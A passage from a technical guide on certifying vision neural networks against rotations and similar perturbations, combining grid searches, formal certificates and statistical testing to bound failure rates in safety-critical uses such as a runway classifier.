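### Certifying a safety-critical component

The case for a proof is strongest when a component's error could injure someone, since a rare failure can then be unacceptable even without an attacker. A grid search is still the right place to start, because it takes little compute and one clear failure is enough to show that the network needs more training.

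If the network passes, the developer can try to certify it over the range that matters in use. Certifying all of a narrow range may be more valuable than certifying part of a wide one, provided that something else in the system detects when the camera leaves the narrow range. Training the network for certification can also help, as it did for the digit and CIFAR-10 networks.

For realistic vision systems, the evidence doesn't yet support relying on such proofs alone. The runway classifier had a certificate for 1% of images at 1 degree, and even certificates for every image would cover only simulated camera movements of existing pictures, without the blur, glare or rain of a real approach. The developer also needs tests under realistic conditions. Showing with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. If neither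 the proofs nor the tests are good enough, the remaining option is to give the network a task where a pilot or a second system can catch its errors.

### Combining a grid with a certificate

A tester can search for failures first, then try to certify only the images where the search finds none. In DeepG's CIFAR-10 rotation test, the network failed on 34 of the 100 images, either unmodified or under random rotations, so only 66 needed a proof. At 2,390 seconds per image, skipping the other 34 saves up to 23 hours.

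A tester can use the grid's margins to decide where to search more finely within a single image. Suppose the image is tested at every whole degree of rotation from −10 to 10 degrees. If the margin is above 2 everywhere except near 7 degrees, where it falls to 0.3, the tester can search between 6 and 8 degrees in steps of 0.05 degrees. This takes about 40 extra tests, compared with about 400 for the whole range.

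If the finer search finds no failure, the verifier still has to cover every interval, but it can use wide ones where the margins are high. Suppose it tries twenty intervals of 1 degree and fails only on the two that meet at 7 degrees. Splitting those two into tenths adds 20 proofs, for a total of 40. Using tenths of a degree throughout would have taken 200.

With several parameters, the verifier may run out of time before it has covered the whole parameter space. Suppose it has proved boxes that make up 99% of the space. If 775 random draws from the remaining 1% all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.39% of that region fails. That is less than 0.0039% of the whole space, or about one setting in 26,000. Sampling from the whole space would take about 78,000 draws, all passing, to establish the same bound. However many draws pass, an attacker might still find a failing setting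 in the unproved 1%.
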